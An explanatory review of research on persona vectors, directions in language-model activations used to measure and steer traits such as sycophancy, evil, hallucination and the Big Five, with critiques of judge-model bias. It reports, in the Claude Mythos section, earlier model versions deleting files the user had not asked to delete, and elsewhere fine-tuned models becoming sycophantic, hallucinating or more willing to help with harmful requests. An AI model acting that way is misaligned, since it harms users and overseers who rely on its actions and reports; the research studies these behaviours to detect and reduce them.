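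Several of the studies use Qwen 2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. "7B" means that it has about 7 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. Parameters stay fixed while the model runs, but activations change with every text. The model has 28 layers, and each produces 3,584 activations per token, so a 200-token response involves about 20 million activations.

We can treat the 3,584 numbers at one layer as coordinates, which makes each token a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A direction in this space is a particular combination of increases and decreases across those numbers. If sycophantic responses generally lie further along some direction than frank ones, a response's position along that direction can serve as a sycophancy score.

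### The persona-vector method

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed an automated way to find such directions, which they call persona vectors. They used Qwen 2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and focused mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (the tendency to make up facts). They also experimented with politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarizes the work.

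The researcher supplies only the name of a trait and a description of it. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the same method and describe its main steps:

1. A language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that the tested model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite.
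2. The same language model writes 40 questions that should bring out the trait. Researchers use half of them to build the direction and keep the rest for testing it.
3. The tested model answers the questions under each prompt, and the researchers record its activations.
4. A judge model scores every response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait.
5. The researchers discard responses that did not follow their prompt. In similar studies, they keep a response to a trait prompt if it scores at least about 50, and a response to an opposite prompt if it scores below 50.
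6. They average the activations over the tokens of each response, and then over all the responses in each group.
7. They subtract one average from the other.

According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the prompts and questions and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The tested model gave ten responses to each question under each prompt, so five prompts and 20 questions produced 1,000 responses in each group before filtering.

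In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used a similar procedure for empathy with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. One prompt told the model to respond with compassion and reflect the person's feelings, while the opposite prompt told it to stick to facts and dismiss the feelings as irrelevant. One question asked how the model would support a close friend who had just lost a job.

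The filter is needed because models do not always follow such prompts. A model trained to be harmless may answer an "evil" prompt with a polite refusal, and including refusals in the "evil" group would bring the two averages closer together.

The last step gives the trait direction:

trait direction = mean activation of responses with the trait − mean activation of responses without it

Averaging over many questions removes most of what is particular to any one of them, such as the subject of job loss. Subtraction removes what both groups share, such as being in English and answering a question. This gives a separate direction for each layer, and researchers usually choose one layer. Feng and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, chose the layer where the direction worked best.

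### Projection and steering

To score a new activation, researchers calculate its projection onto the direction:

projection = (activation · direction) / length of direction

The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with an average of (3, 1) in sycophantic responses and (1, 1) in frank ones. The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length of 2 gives the direction (1, 0). A new response with activations of (2.5, 4) then scores 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5. This is closer to the sycophantic average's score of 3 than to the frank average's score of 1. The new response's second coordinate is far higher than either group's average, but this doesn't affect the score.

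Some researchers skip the division by length, which would make the score 5 instead of 2.5. A projection therefore has no natural unit, so a response that scores 5 for sycophancy and 3 for humor is not necessarily more sycophantic than humorous.

Subtraction cannot remove other differences between the two groups. Suppose the second number measures enthusiasm, and the sycophantic responses are more enthusiastic, with an average of (3, 2). The difference is now (2, 1). An enthusiastic but frank response at (1, 4) scores 2.68, above the midpoint of 2.46 between the two groups, so the projection would wrongly place it with the sycophantic responses. Varied prompts and questions reduce this problem only if enthusiasm and sycophancy do not go together in most of them.

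Steering uses the direction to change the model's activations while it writes:

steered activation = original activation + steering strength × trait direction

Steering with a strength of 1 along the original direction, (2, 0), moves an average frank response from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the average for sycophantic responses. A negative strength moves it the other way. If the model flatters the user more when steered with a positive strength, the direction contributes to sycophancy as well as correlating with it. Steering is the counterpart of the vasopressin injections in hamsters.

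### Results for evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Chen and colleagues tested their directions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They measured the projection at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the measurement cannot simply reflect the response's wording. The judge then scored the response, and higher projections went with higher scores for all three traits.

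However, the correlation may reflect the wording of the prompt. A prompt that tells a model to flatter people will probably produce activations related to flattery even if the model doesn't go on to flatter anyone. The prompts also covered a much wider range than ordinary use does, which probably inflates the correlation, as choosing extreme monkeys did in the lymph-node study. A more informative test would use only ordinary prompts and check whether the projection still predicted which responses the judge rated as sycophantic.

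Karny and colleagues compared projections with people's expectations. They asked online participants to write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot and estimate the chatbot's traits. The estimates differed from the projections on 11 of the 15 traits that could be analyzed. Karny and colleagues interpret this as misjudgment by the participants, but that assumes the projections are right. If keepers' ratings of monkeys didn't match hormone levels, the ratings wouldn't necessarily be wrong. To judge the participants' estimates, we would need to know whether they predicted the chatbots' behavior better than the projections did.

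The results on fine-tuning are stronger. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, which can change its traits unexpectedly. For example, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on wrong answers to mathematics questions, and the models became more evil and sycophantic and hallucinated more. They tried to predict such changes before any training took place, by comparing the responses in the dataset with the responses the model would have given to the same prompts:

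projection difference = mean projection of the dataset's responses − mean projection of the model's own responses

If a dataset's projection difference for sycophancy is large, training on it should make the model more sycophantic. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* tested this on eight datasets, and those with a larger projection difference increased the trait more.

Chen and colleagues also tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. They selected the samples with the highest and lowest projection differences and fine-tuned models on each set. The high samples increased the trait more than random samples did, and the low samples usually had the reverse effect. The pattern remained after they used a language model to remove samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining samples were not obvious examples of it, such as requests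 for romantic roleplay, which scored high for sycophancy.

This is good evidence that the directions measure something real, because the researchers made the prediction before training and a judge could not have made it from the text alone. It also comes closer to comparing individuals than a study of one model's responses does, because fine-tuned versions of a model have different parameters and may behave differently in every conversation. But all the versions came from the same two small models, so they are more like close relatives than a random sample.

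Steering also worked as expected. Adding the evil direction led to responses about unethical acts, adding the sycophancy direction led to flattery, and adding the hallucination direction led to invented facts. Subtracting a direction after fine-tuning reduced the unwanted trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects.

By contrast, adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning kept the model from acquiring the trait, with little or no loss on MMLU. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the added direction already moving the activations toward what fits the dataset, so that training does not have to change the parameters to move them there. When they stop adding the direction, the model keeps most of its earlier character. This result would be hard to explain if the direction were only a by-product of the trait.

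### Altruism ratings and altruistic choices

All of these tests relied on a judge model's rating of how a response sounded. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, compared such ratings with a model's choices, much as primatologists compare ratings with coded behavior. They used 50 moral dilemmas to build a direction for altruism at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B, and then had the model play simple economic games. In the Dictator Game, for example, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say.

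Without steering, the model gave $15 on average. With a steering strength of 3, it gave as much as $55. Steering also made it more generous when it proposed a division that the other player could reject, and when it paid compensation for a loss it had caused. The direction came from responses to moral dilemmas, not from games, so the effect carried over to a new kind of task.

Steering away from altruism worked less well. It made the model slightly more selfish at first, but beyond a strength of −2 the model gave more again in two of the games. Prompts that encouraged self-interest produced about the same ratings and projections as no prompt. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be selfish by default, or that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in its activations. If the second explanation is right, a low projection shows only an absence of altruism, and researchers would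 need a separate direction to measure selfishness.

The ratings and choices did not always match. In the game about compensation, increasing the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but raised the amount offered by only 50 percent. In several games, steering toward forgiveness raised the judge's ratings but made the model's choices less forgiving. After another player had betrayed its trust, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. The unsteered model more often expressed sympathy for the other player's difficulties and discussed what it might gain by investing.

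In this case, the direction seems to have captured forgiving language better than forgiving behavior. If forgiveness means restoring trust, as in the description that Sun and Zhang used, sending less money is a poor sign of it, though one could argue that a small, careful payment is a reasonable way to forgive someone. The same judge model chose which responses were used to find the direction and then rated the steered responses, so its errors could have affected both. The amounts of money are less prone to such errors because the judge only had to find a number in the response.

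Sun and Zhang also tested whether the altruism direction was specific. They built a second direction for the expectation that other players would be altruistic, and asked the model to predict what it would receive. Steering with the second direction changed these predictions more than steering with the first. A direction that responded to any mention of generosity would not have shown this difference, so the model's activations distinguish, at least partly, between being generous and expecting generosity.

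### Steering and the Big Five

Feng and colleagues applied steering to the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe human personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They built a separate direction for each end of each trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. They evaluated their overall system on models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The table shows the judge's scores, from 0 to 100, for six of the ten directions at different steering strengths.

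| Direction | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | not given | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Steering could hardly make the model more dependable, because its score was already close to the maximum. Steering also had little effect on self-interest. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training. That is plausible, but a poorly constructed direction would give the same result. If the model rarely produced clearly selfish responses when prompted, the filter would have left few examples to build the direction from.

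Feng and colleagues also tested the steered model with the BFI-44, a 44-item personality questionnaire. Models' descriptions of themselves often do not match their behavior, so the researchers turned the items into scenarios instead of asking for self-reports, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's responses on a five-point scale. Steering strength and score had a nearly linear relationship, with correlations above .9 for most traits. The result therefore shows agreement between steering and another set of ratings by a judge model.

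The correlations are also weaker evidence of linearity than they seem. In the table, the score for "nervous" rises by 6 points at the first step and by 51 at the last, far from a straight line, but its correlation with steering strength is still .95. Almost any steady increase across a few steering strengths produces a correlation that high. The .95 is also not comparable to the correlations of .2 to .5 found in monkeys, because Feng and colleagues set the steering strengths themselves and averaged the scores over many responses, whereas the monkeys differed naturally and each contributed only a few noisy measurements.

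*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports less successful steering with Llama 3.3 70B, a model about ten times as large as Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers used the model to generate descriptions of 406 fictional characters and Big Five scores for each. They prompted it with these descriptions and used linear regression to find the directions in its activations that best matched the scores. Regression uses the whole range of a trait, whereas a difference of means uses only two groups.

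The resulting directions were good at detecting personality, but steering with them was reliable only when the model had to choose between fixed answers. Steering had limited influence on open-ended responses, or when the prompt contained additional context. A direction can therefore be a useful score without giving much control over behavior. The reverse can also happen, so researchers should test projection and steering separately.

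### A map of 240 traits

A direction for one trait doesn't measure how strong that trait is compared with others. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues built directions for 240 traits and several hundred roles in Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 2 27B. They then compared these directions with each model's average activation when it was told to behave normally or given no instructions.

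They compared them using cosine similarity, which is the projection of one vector onto another after scaling both to a length of 1. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite directions. The table lists some of the traits most and least similar to each model's default activation.

| Model | Most similar | Least similar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, conscientious | poetic, petty, disorganized |
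| Qwen 3 32B | pensive, educational, meticulous | flippant, impulsive, goofy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | strategic, patient, diplomatic | edgy, sarcastic, flippant |

The lists are plausible for models trained to be helpful assistants. The models also differ, in what Lu and colleagues describe as emotional regulation in Gemma, thoughtfulness in Qwen and social warmth in Llama. Trait ratings are supposed to capture differences like these. People could use all three models without knowing which was which and rate them on the same 240 traits, and researchers could compare those ratings with the lists.

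Lu and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the 240 directions differ. This method finds the axis that accounts for the most variation, then the axis that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. A few axes accounted for most of the variation. The main one ran from traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to traits such as "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter".

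The analysis of roles gave a similar main axis, with evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The default activation was close to the consultant end. Much of the difference between trait directions may therefore come from how closely each trait resembles an assistant's usual behavior. This is similar to the general impression behind the classmates' ratings of schoolchildren.

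Lu and colleagues found that a model's activations stayed near the default in conversations about coding and practical tasks, but moved away from it in conversations with emotionally distressed users or about the model's own nature. A model's trait score therefore depends on the conversations in which researchers measure it. The trait directions may also change when the model adopts another persona.

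The table also doesn't show whether Gemma is calmer than Llama. Each model has its own activation space, so the hundredth number in a Gemma activation doesn't correspond to the hundredth number in a Llama activation. "Calm" may be near the top of Gemma's list and lower on Llama's even if Llama is calmer. To compare models, researchers have to convert the projections to a common scale.

### Big Five scores from activations

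Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose a method for this called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI). They give the model three kinds of prompt for each of the Big Five, asking for a high level of the trait, a low level or neutral behavior. The judge scores only the responses to the high and low prompts. PVNI then uses the activations to calculate how far the neutral responses lie along the line from low to high:

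position = (neutral mean − low mean) · (high mean − low mean) / (length of high mean − low mean)²

trait score = low score + position × (high score − low score)

In the two-dimensional example, let the low mean be (1, 1), the high mean (3, 1) and the neutral mean (2.5, 4). The neutral mean's position is (1.5 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 4 = .75, or three-quarters of the way from low to high. If the judge gave the low responses an average of 10 and the high responses 90, the trait score is 10 + .75 × 80 = 70.

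Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using ten sets of prompts. For comparison, they gave the models two standard questionnaires in ten different wordings, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate answers to open-ended questions. The table shows the average scores for two traits, with the standard deviation across the ten versions.

| Method | Qwen, Extraversion | Llama, Extraversion | Qwen, Neuroticism | Llama, Neuroticism |
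|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 42.5 ± 10.4 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 30.6 ± 8.9 |
| Judge's ratings | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 |
| PVNI | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 | 36.5 ± 0.8 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

PVNI was the most stable method for every trait and model, which makes the models easier to tell apart. On Extraversion, Qwen and Llama differ by about four standard deviations with PVNI, but only about one with the shorter questionnaire.

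Stability is a form of reliability, but it doesn't show that scores are accurate. A method that gave every model a score of 50 would be perfectly stable. PVNI is probably stable partly because its judge scores only exaggerated responses, which are easy to judge. Ma and colleagues state that they mainly claim lower variation, not accurate absolute scores.

The methods also differ on which model is more extraverted. PVNI and both questionnaires give Llama the higher score, while the judge's ratings put Qwen ahead by almost 20 points. All four methods rate Qwen as more neurotic, but the judge gives Llama a Neuroticism score of 12, while PVNI gives it 32. If a researcher used PVNI to validate the judge's ratings, it would support the ranking of the two models on Neuroticism but contradict the ranking on Extraversion.

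The scores may differ because PVNI assumes a straight-line relationship between position and trait score. If the judge's score instead rises slowly near both ends and quickly in the middle, a model a third of the way along the line might deserve a score of 12, but PVNI would give it roughly 30. PVNI would also score models near the high end too low. The results for Qwen and Llama mostly fit this explanation. For seven of their ten trait scores, PVNI gives a value closer to 50 than the judge does, and for the other three the two values differ by only about a point or less. The large rise in "nervous" at the last step in Feng and colleagues' table also suggests that the relationship is not always a straight line.

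Researchers could correct for the curve by steering each model to several points along the line and having the judge score its responses at each point. But they would need many more than three models to test whether the corrected scores agree with ratings. With three models, the scores and ratings would rank the models in the same order on a trait by chance one time in six.

### Trait directions in a leading model

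Most of this research uses small open models, because only the companies that make the leading commercial models can read those models' activations. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes using persona vectors to study destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked the model to delete. The experiments used earlier versions of the model, which took these actions more often.

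Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action and had the model continue them with different kinds of steering. Steering with the directions for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model more likely to stop and think, and less likely to do something destructive. In transcripts without steering, these directions were less active before destructive actions than before moments when the model stopped to think.

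A natural correlation and an intervention therefore gave the same result, a combination that is hard to obtain in animal studies. The outcome was also an action, not just a way of talking. The result still calls for some caution because Anthropic tested a large panel of directions and highlighted the groups with reliable effects. In the unsteered transcripts, Anthropic also compared destructive actions with stopping to think, so the directions may predict thinking in general rather than caution about harm.

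Anthropic built its emotion directions from stories about characters who felt each emotion. Steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less. In Lu and colleagues' models, by contrast, "calm" was at the same end of the main axis as "conscientious" and "methodical". The two findings may both be right, since the models and methods differ, but a high calmness score is not enough to conclude that a model is careful.

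Anthropic also compared the final model with the version from before the later stages of training, using the same text for both. The directions related to careful thinking were more active in the final model. Comparing two versions of a model is closer to rating a model's traits than comparing moments in a transcript is. Researchers could extend this by comparing many late versions, whose differences are less obvious, and asking users to rate each one for caution without knowing which version they had.

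## Whether trait directions are independent and stable evidence

Researchers can measure a trait direction almost without error and change it at will, unlike a monkey's cortisol. A precise measurement can still be poor evidence for a rating. The table applies the five tests to trait directions and the animal correlates, and adds a row on whether researchers can change the correlate and observe the result.

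| Test | Cortisol | Heritability | Brain measures | Trait directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the rating | Mostly, but one stressful day can affect both | Partly, because keepers often know which animals are related | Mostly, because software analyzes the scans | Partly, because one judge model often selects the responses and also rates them |
| Varies across the same subjects | Yes | Yes, but few pairs are close relatives | Yes, in small samples | Rarely, because most studies compare prompts within one model |
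| Predicted in advance | Yes, with mixed success | Yes, but nearly every trait is heritable | Yes for the amygdala, no for whole-brain searches | Yes for steering and for the effects of training data |
| Specific to the trait | No, because rank also affects it | No | Little evidence | Partly, because directions overlap |
| Replicates | Poorly, and even the sign varies | Roughly for heritability, poorly for single genes | Yes for freezing and the amygdala, not yet for ratings | Yes for steering, less so across personas |
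| Open to intervention | Yes, but slowly | Only through breeding or fostering | Rarely, and invasively | Yes, exactly and reversibly |

Trait directions are weakest on independence and on variation across subjects. Independence is usually the main strength of a hormone assay or a brain scan, and an animal study automatically includes variation across subjects.

### Shared error between the judge and the direction

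Researchers build a trait direction from responses that passed a judge model's filter, and often use the same judge to produce the ratings that the direction is supposed to predict. Suppose the judge gives higher sycophancy scores to enthusiastic responses. Quietly flattering responses will tend to fail the filter and enthusiastic ones will tend to pass, so the direction will contain some enthusiasm. The same error will affect the judge's later ratings.

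In the extreme case, the two measurements share the whole error:

judge score = trait + bias

projection = trait + bias

Judge scores and projections onto a trait direction can correlate perfectly even when the trait doesn't vary. For example, four responses might be equally sycophantic, with a true value of 50, while their enthusiasm adds 0, 10, 20 and 30 points to both measures. The judge scores and the projections would then both be 50, 60, 70 and 80.

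If the trait does vary, the correlation is still 1, so its size can't tell us how much of the agreement is about sycophancy. Ratings by people can, provided that their errors are unrelated to the judge's. Let the trait, the shared bias and the human error be unrelated, with a variance of 1 each. Then:

r(human rating, projection) = variance of trait / √(variance of human rating × variance of projection) = 1 / √(2 × 2) = .5

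If the trait did not vary, this correlation would be 0, while the judge's would still be 1.

Real judges and directions will share only part of their error. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) measured how much error a judge can introduce when it selects responses, in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. One judge model picked the best of 64 replies to each of 256 requests for advice, and a second judge model scored the same replies. The second judge confirmed only 56 percent of the apparent gain in quality and 28 percent of the gain in how closely the replies matched a human adviser's approach. The rest was random error or a preference peculiar to the first judge. The usual filter for persona vectors keeps every response on the right side of a threshold rather than only the best of 64, so it should let in less of the judge's error.

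The filter matters more when few responses pass it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) built directions from copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved at 17 points during its training. The early copies often failed to express a trait or to write coherently, so their directions came from fewer, more selected responses.

A judge and a direction can share an error even without a filter. In Feng and colleagues' automated method, the judge's scoring rubric, the prompts and the questions all come from the same description of the trait. If that description equates sycophancy with effusive praise, all three will too. Feng and colleagues had several language models write the prompts, including small open ones, and the resulting directions still steered Llama-3-8B well. Steering therefore doesn't depend on one model's wording, but they did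 not test different descriptions of the same trait.

Ma and colleagues' PVNI scores for the Big Five depend less on the judge, because it scores only the two ends of the scale. But a judge that scores every response 10 points too high will still raise the final score by 10 points.

### An audit of 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) was a much larger study that relied more heavily on its judge. It tested persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered clinicians, teachers, AI agents and general personality. A trait counted as "natural" if ordinary responses already scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points, and as "steerable" if ordinary responses scored lower and steering added at least 10. The remaining traits were "intractable", either because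 steering had little effect or because the model would not produce the examples needed to build a direction.

All nine traits of AI agents, such as "resourceful" and "goal-oriented", were natural in both models. Of the 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen but only seven in gpt-oss. Steering increased exaggerated or undesirable traits, such as hyperbole and hallucination, the most.

The score for ordinary responses largely determines these labels, and it involves no trait direction. A quick screen that Zeng and colleagues based only on this score and whether the model refused to produce examples gave the same label as the full procedure for 92.5 percent of traits in Qwen and 88.5 percent in gpt-oss. The audit's description of the two models' traits therefore consists mostly of ratings by a judge model. That judge was gpt-oss, so one of the two models rated itself. Zeng and colleagues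 compared its ratings with those of GPT-4.1-mini on a third model and found similar patterns, but only for three traits.

A psychologist who had not seen the results also sorted the 17 clinician traits into seven desirable and ten undesirable ones. Six traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models, and the psychologist had called all six desirable. None of the undesirable traits was natural. The psychologist's opinion is independent of the judge, but it covers only which traits are desirable. To check the ratings of how strongly the models showed each trait, the psychologist would have had to rate the responses.

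### Which controls remove shared error

Researchers can check a trait direction by comparing it with a random direction of the same length. They can also shuffle the labels, assigning the responses to the two groups at random, and build a direction from the difference between the groups. If either of these directions works as well as the trait direction, the result has nothing to do with the trait.

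However, neither control removes errors shared by the direction and the judge. If a judge gives enthusiastic replies higher sycophancy scores, a direction that captures enthusiasm will easily predict those scores better than a random one. Human raters are a better check, though people may also mistake enthusiasm for flattery. Unseen situations help if they include some where a sycophantic reply would be subdued rather than enthusiastic, such as when the user is grieving. The best check is an outcome that needs almost no judgment, such as the sums of money in Sun and Zhang's games.

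Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the most complete set of controls. They compared their judge with human raters, who agreed closely with it, and with a second judge model. They also ran random and shuffled controls, and tested steering on neutral prompts they had not used to build the directions. But these tests measured the effect of steering, so they are weaker evidence on whether a projection is an accurate score. Zeng and colleagues ran neither random nor shuffled controls, and list this as a limitation.

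### Differences within a model and between models

A keeper who rates one monkey as more fearful than another is comparing individuals, but most persona-vector results compare prompts or responses within one model. The equivalent animal study would measure a single monkey's cortisol and behavior on a hundred days. It might show that she is more timid when her cortisol is high, but it could not show that timid monkeys have more cortisol than bold ones.

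Projections and ratings can be positively related within each model but negatively related between models. Suppose that, within each of two models, responses with higher projections for sycophancy receive higher ratings. The first model's projections range from 1 to 3 and its ratings from 20 to 40, while the second model's projections range from 4 to 6 and its ratings from 10 to 30. The second model has higher projections but is rated less sycophantic overall.

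The numbers in this example are also meaningful only if the two models' projections are comparable, and usually they are not. In the earlier example, sycophantic responses have average activations of (3, 1) and frank ones (1, 1). We could copy that model, swap the two activations, and adjust the next layer to read them in the new order. The copy would produce exactly the same text as the original, so no rater could tell them apart. But its sycophantic responses would average (1, 3), and its direction for sycophancy would be (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), so the cosine similarity between the two directions would be 0. If we scored the copy with the original's direction, sycophantic and frank responses would both get 1.

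*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that the same method works with any reversible linear change to a layer's activations, including stretching and rotation. There is therefore no reason to expect separately trained models to share coordinates.

Versions of one model are easier to compare, because later training starts from the earlier coordinates. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built directions after 0.22 percent of OLMo's initial training, and these still steered the finished model toward the same traits. But the coordinates or the directions had changed, since the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about .3 with those from the end of initial training. A researcher who compared projections across such distant versions could mistake a change in the direction for a change in the trait.

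### A comparison of 14 models

Researchers can compare the pattern of similarities among directions instead of the raw directions. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to questionnaires with 16 scales for traits and feelings such as empathy, loneliness and neuroticism. They built a direction for each scale in each of 14 Llama and Qwen models. They then calculated the cosine similarity of all 120 pairs of directions and tested whether scales that correlated in the students also had similar directions.

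The match was .66 in the largest Qwen model trained to follow instructions and at most .14 in the seven base models, which had not had this further training. Comparing patterns this way works if one model's coordinates are a rotation of another's, but not if they are stretched. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a similarity of .6.

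Hsu and colleagues also gave each model a student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to predict the student's answers to the others. In the larger models' predictions, the scales correlated with each other more strongly than they did in real students. Across the 14 models, those with a closer match in activations tended to exaggerate these correlations more (r = .68, 95 percent confidence interval .19 to .87). Adjusting for model size made almost no difference.

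This is a rare correlation across models, and it doesn't depend on a judge model, because the behavior scores came from numbered answers. But the effective sample is smaller than 14, because the sample is seven pairs of closely related models from two families. The correlation was .90 among the seven instruction-trained models and .17 among the seven base models, but the difference was not significant with so few models (p = .064).

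The base models also give reason to doubt that the pattern in the activations produces the behavior. The largest Qwen base model exaggerated the human correlations by 28 percent, although its directions hardly matched the human pattern (.13). Hsu and colleagues conclude that they found an association but have not shown that the directions produce the answers. They also measured how a model predicts other people's answers, and a model could represent lonely or neurotic people well without being lonely or neurotic itself. The result therefore supports trait ratings of models only indirectly.

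A direct test would need ratings and projections on a common scale for many unrelated models, since close relatives add less information.

### Inheritance between models

None of these studies estimates a counterpart of heritability, which would be the share of variation in a trait score associated with a model's ancestry. The closest results come from *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), in which Hunter, Terry and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on three other models' responses to questions that were not meant to bring out any particular trait.

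Llama's trait scores tended to move toward those of the model that generated its fine-tuning data. For each trait, Hunter and colleagues compared how far this source model differed from the original Llama with how far the fine-tuned Llama moved. The correlation was .90 when the source was Qwen3-8B and .71 when it was GPT-4.1-mini. For Nvidia's Nemotron it was .38, which was no better than chance. The resemblance is more like an infant's to its foster mother than like genetic inheritance, because Llama started from its own parameters and the other model only supplied examples.

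They also found that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B toward one trait changed its other traits, and that on average these changes brought it closer to the base model from which Alibaba had developed it. Across 24 traits, the average change correlated .88 with the difference between the two models, or .72 after they adjusted for a general pull toward the middle of the scale.

To estimate a real counterpart of heritability, researchers could fine-tune several base models on the same set of varied data sources, then calculate how much of the variation in a trait the base model explains and how much the data explain. This would separate the two more cleanly than zoo studies can separate genes from upbringing. But as in animals, a heritable rating could still be mislabeled, for example if one base model wrote long responses and the judge mistook length for conscientiousness.

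### The same trait under different personas

Researchers usually build a trait direction while the model behaves as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) instead used prompts to give a model various personas and built the directions again under each. The directions for traits such as assertiveness depended on the persona. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and were associated with differences in the effects of steering and in how well the directions detected the trait.

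A change of persona can therefore cause some of the same problems within one model that a change of coordinates causes between two. A low projection onto the default direction might mean that the model is not being assertive, or that it is being assertive in a way this direction doesn't capture. An assay would have a similar problem if it measured cortisol accurately in the morning but responded partly to another hormone in the afternoon.

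A trait direction that is accurate only for the default assistant would be a particular problem for trait ratings, because people rate models in all kinds of conversations. Lu and colleagues found that activations moved away from the default when users were emotionally distressed. Sycophancy may matter a great deal in those conversations, yet a sycophancy direction built from the default assistant's responses may be least accurate there. Researchers could build the direction under several personas and use it as a score only where the versions agree.

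The direction also depends on how the trait is drawn out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared several methods and found that all of them produced directions that worked for steering, but each captured a different aspect of the trait. Two studies of "evil" may therefore measure somewhat different things, much as two studies of anxious macaques did.

### How traits group in behavior and in activations

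If trait directions are specific, traits that are opposites in behavior should have opposite directions, and traits that go together should have similar ones. Hunter and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment by fine-tuning 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each toward a different trait. They ran each copy on the same 50 neutral prompts and calculated how far its average activations had moved from the original's. This measure compares two versions of a model, so it differs from a persona vector, which compares two kinds of response.

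All 276 pairs of these directions had positive cosine similarities, from .09 to .84. Even traits with opposite effects on behavior, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, did not have opposite directions. The main reason is that fine-tuning shifted every copy in one common direction. This common part made up about 52 percent of each direction's length, so two directions that shared only this part would have a similarity of .52 × .52, or about .27. The positive values are therefore mostly evidence about fine-tuning in general.

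After the common part was removed, traits that were opposites in behavior were still no more opposed in activations than random pairs (p = .68). Hunter and colleagues had also found six groups of traits that rose and fell together in behavior, but only one, Empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. With a 5 percent risk of a false positive for each group, the chance that at least one of the six would reappear by luck is about 26 percent.

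One explanation is that the behavioral groups came partly from the judge. If the judge gave unpleasant-sounding responses poor scores on several traits at once, those traits would form a group without having anything in common inside the model, like the courtesy and honesty of the schoolchildren. Another explanation is that neutral prompts didn't bring out the traits. A model trained to be spiteful may differ from the others only when someone provokes it, just as nervous and calm monkeys may have the same baseline cortisol but react differently to a stranger. Repeating the measurement with prompts designed to elicit each trait would help distinguish these explanations.

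The groups in behavior seem fairly reliable. In later experiments with newer models and 19 traits, Hunter and colleagues found the same three groups in all three models they tested. The judge's scores also agreed well with a second judge model's (.92), although the researchers only spot-checked them against human raters.

The same experiments found that changing one trait in a model's behavior, by prompting or by training, typically changed the other traits about a quarter as much. Surprisingly, fine-tuning models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests. Any "cooperative" direction built from those models would probably contain some of this compliance.

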